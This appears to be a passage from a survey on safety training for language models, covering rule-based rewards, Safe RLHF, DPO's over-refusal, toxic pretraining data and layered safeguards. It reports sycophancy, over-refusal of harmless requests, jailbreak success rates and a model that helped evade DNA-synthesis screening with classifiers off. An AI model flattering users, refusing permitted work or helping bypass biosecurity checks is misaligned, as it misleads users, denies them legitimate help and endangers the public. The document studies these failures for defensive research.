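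General principles still leave the grading model to decide what counts as harmful. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided OpenAI's policy into simple yes-or-no statements, such as "Response contains a short apology" or that it criticizes the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. The total reward is then

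total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁ × p(statement 1) + w₂ × p(statement 2) + …

The system also uses the probability that an answer belongs to a broader class, such as ideal or unacceptable. The team fitted the numbers w₁, w₂ and so on to computer-generated answers whose correct ranking followed from the policy. For a request the model should refuse, a short and polite refusal ranks first, a judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a harmful answer ranks last.

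Mu and colleagues tuned the grader's instructions using only 518 answers labeled by people. The grader's average accuracy ranged from 44 percent with the smallest model to 94 percent with the largest. On a score that combines safety with usefulness, the rule-based method reached 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback about safety. A model trained only for helpfulness scored 95.8, so the human feedback lowered the combined score, which the team attributes to excessive caution.

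### Separate scores for help and harm

A single reward also hides conflicts between being helpful and being harmless. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organized. A labeler who can make only one choice has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and different labelers will weigh them differently.

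Dai and colleagues had labelers mark each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, then rank the two answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The labels make zero the boundary between harmful answers, which should score above it, and harmless ones, which should score below it. An ordinary reward has no such boundary.

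Reinforcement learning then solves a constrained problem:

maximize the average reward, subject to: average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer sets the strictness of the limit with d. During training, the software subtracts λ × (average cost + d) from the average reward. It raises λ while the model breaks the limit and lowers λ once the model is within the limit, so the developer doesn't have to fix the balance between helpfulness and harm in advance. After three rounds of training, human evaluators rated a model with 7 billion weights more helpful and less harmful than before. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset of this kind, also reported better results on both measures from two sets of judgments than from one.

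Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every possible answer but replaced it with a limit on the average cost, because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce the stricter version. An average can hide rare failures. If 99 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies the limit when d is 0.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets even the limit on average cost, and proposes a version designed to meet it with high confidence. A learned model scores the cost, so the guarantee could still fail where the scores are wrong.

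### Results from 2025 and 2026

In recent comparisons, reinforcement learning generally outperforms SFT, though by varying amounts. Jia and colleagues trained two reasoning models on the requests in STAR-1, the small set of safety examples. For SFT, they also used the answers in STAR-1. For reinforcement learning, the models wrote their own answers, and an existing reward model scored them. The table also includes contrastive pivot optimization (CPO), a preference method trained on pairs from another dataset, R2D-R1.

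| Model and method | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Science | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5% | 46.9% |
| With CPO | 0.59 | 0.41 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8% | 74.7% |
| With CPO | 0.79 | 0.55 | 53.5% | 68.3% |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3% | 75.2% |

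Reinforcement learning gave the best safety scores for both models and reduced their reasoning ability little or not at all. Unlike SFT, it also barely changed how uncertain the DeepSeek model was at words such as "wait" when it solved mathematics problems.

AttaQ scores answers with a reward model, which may favor a method that trains against a similar one. AIR-Bench uses GPT-4o to count refusals, so its gain of 0.07 for each model is better evidence. But the reward model used in training also added information from many human preferences outside STAR-1, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

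The CPO results come closer to doing so, because Jia and colleagues also used R2D-R1 for SFT. On AIR-Bench, Qwen3-8B did better with CPO than with SFT (0.55 versus 0.43), while the DeepSeek model scored 0.41 with either method.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn*, compared more methods on Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their own method, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning, scored highest. With its average score set to 100, SFT scored about 63, DPO 85, and two forms of reinforcement learning 93 and 95. The scores again came from a reward model.

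In a much smaller test, Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, found that DPO alone lowered the share of harmless answers from 42 to 36 percent. The difference was only three answers out of 50, the model had just 350 million weights, and DPO had half as much training as SFT, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

None of these results shows that the gains last. As with SFT, later fine-tuning can erode them.

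### How training enlarges small errors

The tilting that makes harmful answers rare can also make bad answers common if the reward model scores them too high. A smaller β strengthens both effects. In the earlier example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 cut the harmful answer's probability from 0.55 to 0.03 percent. But if a bad answer starts with a probability of 0.1 percent and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above all the others, its probability rises to 13 percent with β at 1 and to 96 percent with β at 0.5.

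InstructGPT made an error of this kind when asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts. Labelers may have preferred cautious answers even to simple questions, and the reward model learned the same preference.

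Developers can correct some errors by collecting comparisons of the new model's answers, retraining the reward model on them and running reinforcement learning again. Dai and colleagues did this in each of their three rounds. From the second round onward, they also searched for requests that still led to harmful answers and added them to the data. Developers can make corrections faster with rules, because they can add a statement about the unwanted behavior without collecting new comparisons.

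Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, can arise without any error in the reward model. If a user states a mistaken opinion, some labelers may prefer an answer that agrees with it. Suppose 60 percent choose the flattering answer and 40 percent the accurate one. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the two answers start out equally likely, the exact solution with β at 0.1 gives the flattering one a probability of

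1.5¹⁰ / (1.5¹⁰ + 1) ≈ 0.98

A modest preference among labelers has become near-certain behavior. With β at 1, the probability would be 0.60, the same as the labelers' split.

InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of such prompts in the training data rather than to labelers preferring agreement, and they expected that collecting more would greatly reduce the problem. The same remedy should help with flattery if labelers check the facts before choosing an answer. Relying on users' ratings could make flattery worse, since the people being flattered would be grading the answers.

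The same arithmetic applies when labelers disagree for good reasons. If 60 percent want a blunt answer and 40 percent a gentle one, training with a small β produces a model that is almost always blunt. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one person judged each comparison, so many disagreements never appeared in the data. Ouyang and colleagues suggest collecting several judgments per comparison and giving more weight to a minority group's judgments when a text particularly affects that group. A developer could also train a model that adapts to different groups' preferences, but someone would still have to choose the groups and set limits for all of them.

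More precise instructions help when labelers agree on the goal but overlook something. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some labelers favored answers about self-harm that gave a U.S. suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries.

### Over-refusal under DPO

DPO can make a model comply with far fewer harmful requests, but it can also make the model refuse many harmless ones. Cherednichenko and Klypa measured this in September 2026 on eight open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion weights. They gave each base model SFT without a safety focus, then trained it with DPO on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows averages over the eight models. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, and the other two tests of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

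| Training | Harmful requests fulfilled (HarmBench) | Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | Harmless requests refused (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% |

DPO cut harmful compliance to about an eighth of its previous level but raised refusals on OR-Bench about seventeenfold. One DPO model declined to explain how to make a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes, claiming this was malicious and illegal. DPO also lowered the average quality of answers to ordinary instructions from 4.3 to 3.9 on a five-point scale.

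IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, avoided most of the over-refusal but gave much weaker protection. SafeDPO uses safe and unsafe labels to correct the order of pairs, but still refused many harmless requests.

Cherednichenko and Klypa trace the problem partly to how DPO weights its examples. Suppose that before DPO begins, the model gives the safe answer 20 times the probability of the harmful one. DPO's weights depend only on how these probabilities have changed since the start, so this pair gets an initial weight of 0.5, the same as a pair ranked the wrong way round. As a result, DPO keeps adjusting the probabilities of answers that are already in the right order.

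Their method, Suan, uses the current probabilities instead:

weight = σ(log[p_new(rejected) / p_new(chosen)] − τ)

With the paper's setting of τ = 1, the pair in the example gets a weight of only 0.018, so training concentrates on pairs the model still gets wrong. Suan also penalizes each answer separately for moving away from its starting probability, which limits likelihood displacement. Of the two changes that had the same DPO loss, the one that doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected answer's gets a penalty of 0.12, while the one that reduces them to a half and an eighth of their starting values gets 0.52. When Google's Gemma 2 was trained with each method, the probability of preferred answers fell markedly under DPO and SafeDPO, but not under Suan.

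Suan refused about an eighth as many harmless requests as DPO on OR-Bench, but it fulfilled more than twice as many harmful ones on HarmBench. A developer whose main concern is dangerous requests might choose DPO. A general chatbot receives far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so Suan would probably suit it better.

The comparison may favor Suan, because the researchers chose its settings using some of the same tests and used the published defaults for the other methods. They partly checked for this by trying several values of β on Llama 3.1. Suan refused fewer harmless requests than DPO and SafeDPO at every value, and gave more helpful answers. The researchers did not test Suan against determined attackers or compare it with full reinforcement learning.

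## The methods measured side by side and in combination

Most studies test a single method with their own models, prompts and scoring. If filtering halves toxicity in one study and DPO cuts it by a third in another, those figures do not show which method works better. A few experiments that applied several methods to the same model suggest that the methods affect each other, so the text a developer removes before pretraining can change how well fine-tuning works.

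### Prompting, SFT and DPO on the same small models

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on models trained on different amounts of toxic text. The models shared the design of Olmo-1B, an open model with about one billion weights. The clean text came from C4, a web crawl that Google had cleaned with a blocklist, and the toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules. The researchers kept the amount of clean text constant and varied the toxic share from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 points. They trained each version twice from different random starting points.

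They then tried to make the models less toxic. For prompting, they added a paragraph asking for outputs that were "respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". For SFT, they used large public collections of instructions and answers, and for DPO, they used UltraFeedback, a public set of compared answers. They tested the models on 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a set of harmless passages and toxic ones that target 13 demographic groups. Perspective API scored the outputs from 0 to 100, where higher is more toxic.

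| Pretraining data and later method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 41.40 | 31.15 |
| Clean data, with prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 |
| Clean data, with SFT | 39.27 | 28.00 |
| Clean data, with DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 10% toxic data | 49.50 | 46.08 |
| 10% toxic data, with prompt | 29.07 | 24.84 |
| 10% toxic data, with SFT | 37.62 | 25.78 |
| 10% toxic data, with DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 |

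Without any later treatment, the toxic data raised the model's toxicity scores by 8 points on one test and 15 on the other. But after each of the three treatments, the model with toxic data was less toxic than the clean model given the same treatment. The difference was largest for DPO, which lowered the clean model's scores by only 2.5 and 1.5 points but lowered the scores of the model with toxic data by 22 and 33.

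The ranking of the methods varies across the table. On the clean model, the prompt was the most effective of the three on ToxiGen and the least effective on RealToxicityPrompts, where it changed almost nothing. It is a little surprising that the prompt had any effect, since a base model has not learned to follow instructions. The model may simply have continued the prompt's polite tone.

With DPO, more toxic data helped only up to a point. The ToxiGen score fell from 38.86 with no toxic data to 33.91 at 5 percent and 27.45 at 10 percent, barely changed at 15 percent, and rose to 29.34 at 20 percent. With SFT, the score stayed between 37 and 40 at every percentage. DPO raised the average prediction error on ordinary web text by 0.11 for both models in the table, so the greater benefit from DPO did not come with greater damage to the model's general ability.

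Li and colleagues also tested labeling the training text. This scored 18.99 on ToxiGen, better than anything in the table, but 30.09 on RealToxicityPrompts, hardly better than no treatment. Strongly editing the activations of the model trained with 10 percent toxic data gave the lowest scores, 2.63 and 7.11, but raised the prediction error by 0.61, more than five times as much as DPO did. A weaker edit scored 16.25 and 20.09 and raised the error by only 0.03.

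### Why toxic training data could make detoxification easier

Li and colleagues' explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. The researchers measured the overlap, which they called entanglement, as

entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

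Here each v is a vector of length 1, so the result is 0 if the concept is separate from all others and 1 if it shares a direction with another. If toxicity overlaps with another concept, such as religion, training that suppresses one will also disturb the other.

Some overlap is unavoidable. With N directions in M dimensions, the largest entanglement is at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)). The researchers trained toy models with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, for which the formula gives 0.43. Concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others. Adding examples of them reduced their entanglement toward the average.

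The billion-weight models showed a similar pattern. Simple classifiers recognized toxic passages slightly better from the activations of the model trained with 25 percent forum text than from those of the clean model. Of the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 11 were toxic words in the model with forum text, compared with 6 in the clean model.

This evidence fits the idea that clearer concepts made DPO work better, but doesn't prove it. The more toxic model may simply have had more room to improve, although that can't explain why it ended up less toxic than the clean one. The result also fits the earlier argument that a toxicity filter removes the examples that teach a model to recognize abuse. But the result isn't a reason to add weapons research to the training data, because a model that learned to recognize dangerous facts more clearly would also know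 those facts.

### What this comparison leaves out

The SFT rows are a weak test of SFT as a safety method because Li and colleagues used general-purpose instruction data. The PALMS experiment, by contrast, used 80 answers written to change the model's behavior on sensitive topics. UltraFeedback is also a general collection, so DPO on comparisons chosen for safety might have worked better on the clean model. Developers usually run DPO after SFT, so part of the effect in the DPO rows may come from SFT.

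One automatic classifier produced all the toxicity scores. Such classifiers can treat the name of a minority group as a sign of abuse, which matters for a test built around such groups. The models were also tiny by current standards and were trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens. The researchers advise developers to find the best share of toxic data by experiment instead of copying their 10 percent.

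Average toxicity also doesn't measure how often a model complies with harmful requests. The researchers tested that separately by running an automated attack on 200 harmful requests. It succeeded on 80 percent of them against the clean model and 82 percent against the model with toxic data, so the toxic data gave no protection by itself. With strong activation editing, the rates fell to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the model with toxic data, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. The researchers didn't report this test for the models with SFT or DPO.

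### When training scores improve but behavior does not

Other small models have responded to DPO very differently. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports three attempts to use DPO to stop a Brazilian Portuguese model with one billion weights from complying with harmful requests. None reversed the behavior, and the developers then used SFT on safety examples.

DPO's training scores can look perfect while the model behaves much as before. DPO counts a pair as correctly ranked if training has raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Suppose the chosen answer is a refusal with a starting probability of 0.001, and the rejected answer is a harmful one with a starting probability of 0.9. Training multiplies the first by 20 and reduces the second by a tenth. The pair now counts as correct, and a dataset of such pairs would give 100 percent accuracy, but the model refuses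 only 2 percent of the time and gives the harmful answer 81 percent of the time.

SFT may avoid this problem because its loss depends on the refusal's actual probability. A refusal with a probability of 0.02 still produces a high loss, so training continues to raise that probability. The Manacá developers attribute DPO's failure to the model's strong initial tendency to comply, combined with a small dataset. DPO did work on the eight larger models that Cherednichenko and Klypa trained on about 27,000 pairs. These results suggest that DPO works with enough data and a suitable starting model. They also show why developers need to check the answers a model writes freely.

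Comparisons between SFT and preference learning also depend on the settings. *QA-LIGN* (2025) trained a DPO baseline on 1,600 harmful requests, using a safety-trained Llama model's answers as the preferred ones and an uncensored version's answers as the rejected ones. Smaller training batches might make the model safer, but they also made it noticeably less helpful on innocent requests. A team that tunes its own method carefully and runs the alternative on default settings can therefore create a difference that has little to do with the methods.

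"Equal training" can mean an equal number of steps or an equal amount of computation. The two can differ greatly, because in reinforcement learning the model writes new answers during training. *QA-LIGN* compares its reinforcement learning method with two DPO models, one trained for the same number of steps and the other for eight times as many.

Over-refusal is a problem for both types of training. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, looked for prompts that often led a model to give harmful answers, then fine-tuned the model on its own safe answers to the hardest ones. On two Llama 3 models, this cut the attack success rate from 11.5 and 20.1 percent to between 1 and 3 percent. But the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resembled attacks rose from 14–22 percent to 74–94 percent.

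When the team mixed in an equal number of harmless prompts that looked like attacks, these refusals fell to 30–51 percent on the larger model and 52–72 percent on the smaller one, while the attack success rate rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. The training method stayed the same, so the large drop in refusals came from the choice of harmless examples. A developer with an over-refusal problem might do better to improve these examples before switching between SFT and DPO.

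### Choosing by user, cost and durability

Many organizations can't choose freely among the five methods. For example, a company that rents access to a model can write a system prompt but can't filter the pretraining data. The table compares the methods on practical grounds, with rough time estimates for a large developer.

| Method | What it changes | Who can use it | Main cost | Time to correct a mistake | Common side effect | Durability |
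|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training data, and through it the weights | Whoever pretrains the model | A new pretraining run | Months | Loss of harmless text | High for specialized facts, low for tone |
| SFT | Weights | Anyone with the weights or a fine-tuning service | Good example answers | Days to weeks | Over-refusal | Later fine-tuning can erode it |
| Preference learning | Weights | Mostly those with the weights | Comparisons and more computation | Days to weeks | Over-refusal, flattery | Later fine-tuning can erode it |
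| System prompt | Text in the prompt | Anyone who builds a product on the model | Extra tokens in each conversation | Minutes to a day | Unexpected behavior after small edits | Until someone deletes or overrides it |
| Prompt screening | Which prompts reach the model | Whoever runs the service | Computation on each request | Hours to weeks | Blocked harmless requests | As long as the service runs it |

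Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar ordering, in which longer-lasting changes generally take more computation. They rate the computation needed as very high for data filtering, which makes "fundamental" changes; moderate to high for fine-tuning, which makes "persistent" changes; and negligible to moderate for controls that act while the model runs, which make "superficial" changes.

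Durability is a drawback when the change is a mistake. If a filter wrongly removes most text in a dialect, the developer can't restore it with a quick edit and may not notice the loss until the model is finished. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls pretraining data a powerful means of control but warns that experiments with it are expensive, prone to error and slow to give results.

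Classifiers are faster to correct. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that by July 1 the company had a new classifier that blocked one known technique for getting around its safeguards in more than 99 percent of cases. Because the figure covers only that technique, it is better evidence of how quickly a classifier can be corrected than of how well it blocks attacks in general.

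Fine-tuning can also affect safety in ways that a count of refusals would miss. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), researchers trained a Mistral model on Dolly, an ordinary collection of instructions, and then sent it harmful requests. Among the answers that weren't refusals, the average toxicity, the highest toxicity and the variation between answers all rose. Repeated runs of the same model could also produce different verdicts on the same request. A single test after fine-tuning may therefore make a model look safer or less safe than it is.

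Governments can also use these methods by placing requirements on developers. Ball and Hackemann point out that the techniques can also suppress content most people would not call harmful. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese companies also reportedly filter training data with keyword lists. Control of public text can affect developers in other countries too. Ball and Hackemann cite several studies in which Western models gave censored answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, and attribute this to the text available for training in that language.

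### Why an open-weight release gives up the input-time controls

The developer's servers normally supply the system prompt and the prompt classifier, which are separate from the model's weights. Someone who downloads the weights can therefore run the model on another computer without either one. That person chooses the whole prompt and decides whether to screen it.

The developer can still publish a recommended system prompt and a classifier with the weights. A company that wants a safe product will probably use them, so they still help prevent accidents and misuse by that company's users. They don't protect against a person who wants harmful output and controls the computer running the model.

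Only the training-time methods remain when a model's weights are released, and some are easier to remove than others. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* calls safeguards added after pretraining ineffective for open-weight models because fine-tuning easily removes them. Data filtering held up much longer in the biology experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, although undoing it still takes few resources. O'Brien also reports seeing little work on data filtering from developers of open models, who arguably need it most.

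An open-weight release is also permanent. A developer that finds a serious flaw in a hosted model can change the classifier or switch the model off. If the weights are public, the developer can publish a safer version, but people can keep using their copies of the old one. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has a section on stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

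### How developers combine the methods in 2026

The largest developers combine several methods. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, covers five practices used against weapons development and cyberattacks. Data filtering before pretraining and safety training after it shape the model itself. Developers then use testing before release to help decide whether to release the model and how to design its other safeguards. Once the model is in use, they rely on monitoring and on access control, which limits who can use which abilities.

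System prompts are not among the five. This fits the evidence that instructions are useful for setting a model's default behavior but poor at stopping someone determined to get around them.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes a similar combination of model alignment, isolated test environments, safeguards that block content, and monitoring. These layers need adjustment with each new model. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported its GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards, and that it had changed the boundary between what they answer and what they refuse.

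*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic uses access control to offer one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial research in those fields can apply for Mythos. Data filtering could not produce this arrangement with a single set of weights, because removing knowledge from the model would remove it for the approved researchers too.

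The public version's safeguards also cause false alarms. When a classifier flagged a request to the first Fable model, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests. This rate isn't directly comparable with the much lower 0.05 percent of exchanges flagged in Anthropic's trial of weapons classifiers on Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many exchanges and the Fable safeguards also cover cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

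By September Anthropic had reduced the false alarms, according to its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1. But the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic expected them to keep blocking some harmless uses. It had chosen a wider safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks.

Much of the protection against biological misuse in Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest models has to come from refusals, classifiers and access control, because the models clearly retain a great deal of specialized biology despite whatever filtering the companies do. Anthropic judged that its 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. SecureBio, an independent group, reported in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's model got about 61 percent of the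 questions it answered right on a difficult virology test, compared with 21.6 percent for human experts.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well such combinations work. Bengio and colleagues note that developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that there is little evidence on how well those safeguards work across real uses.

### The arithmetic of layers

The case for combining methods is that a harmful request has to get past all of them. Suppose a service has three safeguards, and each misses 10 percent of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

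0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

Independence means that a request which has fooled one safeguard is no more likely than any other to fool the next. In practice, a cleverly disguised request may well fool several. If the same 10 percent of requests defeat all three safeguards, the second and third add nothing and 10 percent still get through. The general formula is

P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed)

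Even a small overlap in what the safeguards miss greatly increases the share of harmful requests that get through. Suppose 2 percent of harmful requests get past all three safeguards, and the safeguards fail independently on the rest. If each safeguard misses 10 percent of harmful requests overall, it misses about 8.2 percent of the rest. The total share that gets past all three is then 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³, or about 2.05 percent.

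| Overlap between failures | Harmful requests that get through, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (independent) | 10 |
| 2% of requests defeat all three | 205 |
| The same 10% defeat all three | 1,000 |

In the middle case, nearly all the failures come from the 2 percent, so making the safeguards better at catching the other requests would hardly help. The developer would need a safeguard that uses different information. A model's refusals and a prompt classifier both depend on recognizing danger in the text of a request, so the same disguised wording may get past both. A limit on flagged requests per account depends on the user's history instead. Data filtering fails when the filter misses the documents on some topic, and it then offers no protection against any request about that topic, however the user words it.

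In Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers, 86 percent of computer-generated attacks succeeded against the model with safety training alone, and 4.4 percent succeeded with the classifiers added. The prompt and answer classifiers together therefore missed about 5 percent (4.4 / 86) of the attacks that could beat the model. A developer could not learn this conditional rate by testing the classifiers only on attacks that the model already refuses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers and outside researchers have begun to estimate the risk that remains when safeguards are combined.

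Extra safeguards also add false alarms. If each of three safeguards wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or almost 3 percent. If they all block the same harmless requests, the total stays at 1 percent. Safeguards that make independent mistakes miss fewer attacks but wrongly refuse more requests, unless a flag from one safeguard only triggers a closer check by another.

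Testing safeguards together can also hide the failure of one of them. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on requests for help in evading the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. With all the production safeguards on, every version refused every request. With the biology classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same condition. In some cases the early version replaced the dangerous genetic sequence with a harmless one before helping, but SecureBio warned that the help could still apply to dangerous sequences.

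A test of the complete system would have missed this failure. The failure would have mattered if an attacker had bypassed the classifiers, or if OpenAI had switched them off for trusted researchers. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, 2026, and received updated versions on November 6. With the classifiers off, the model now refused every request in the test.
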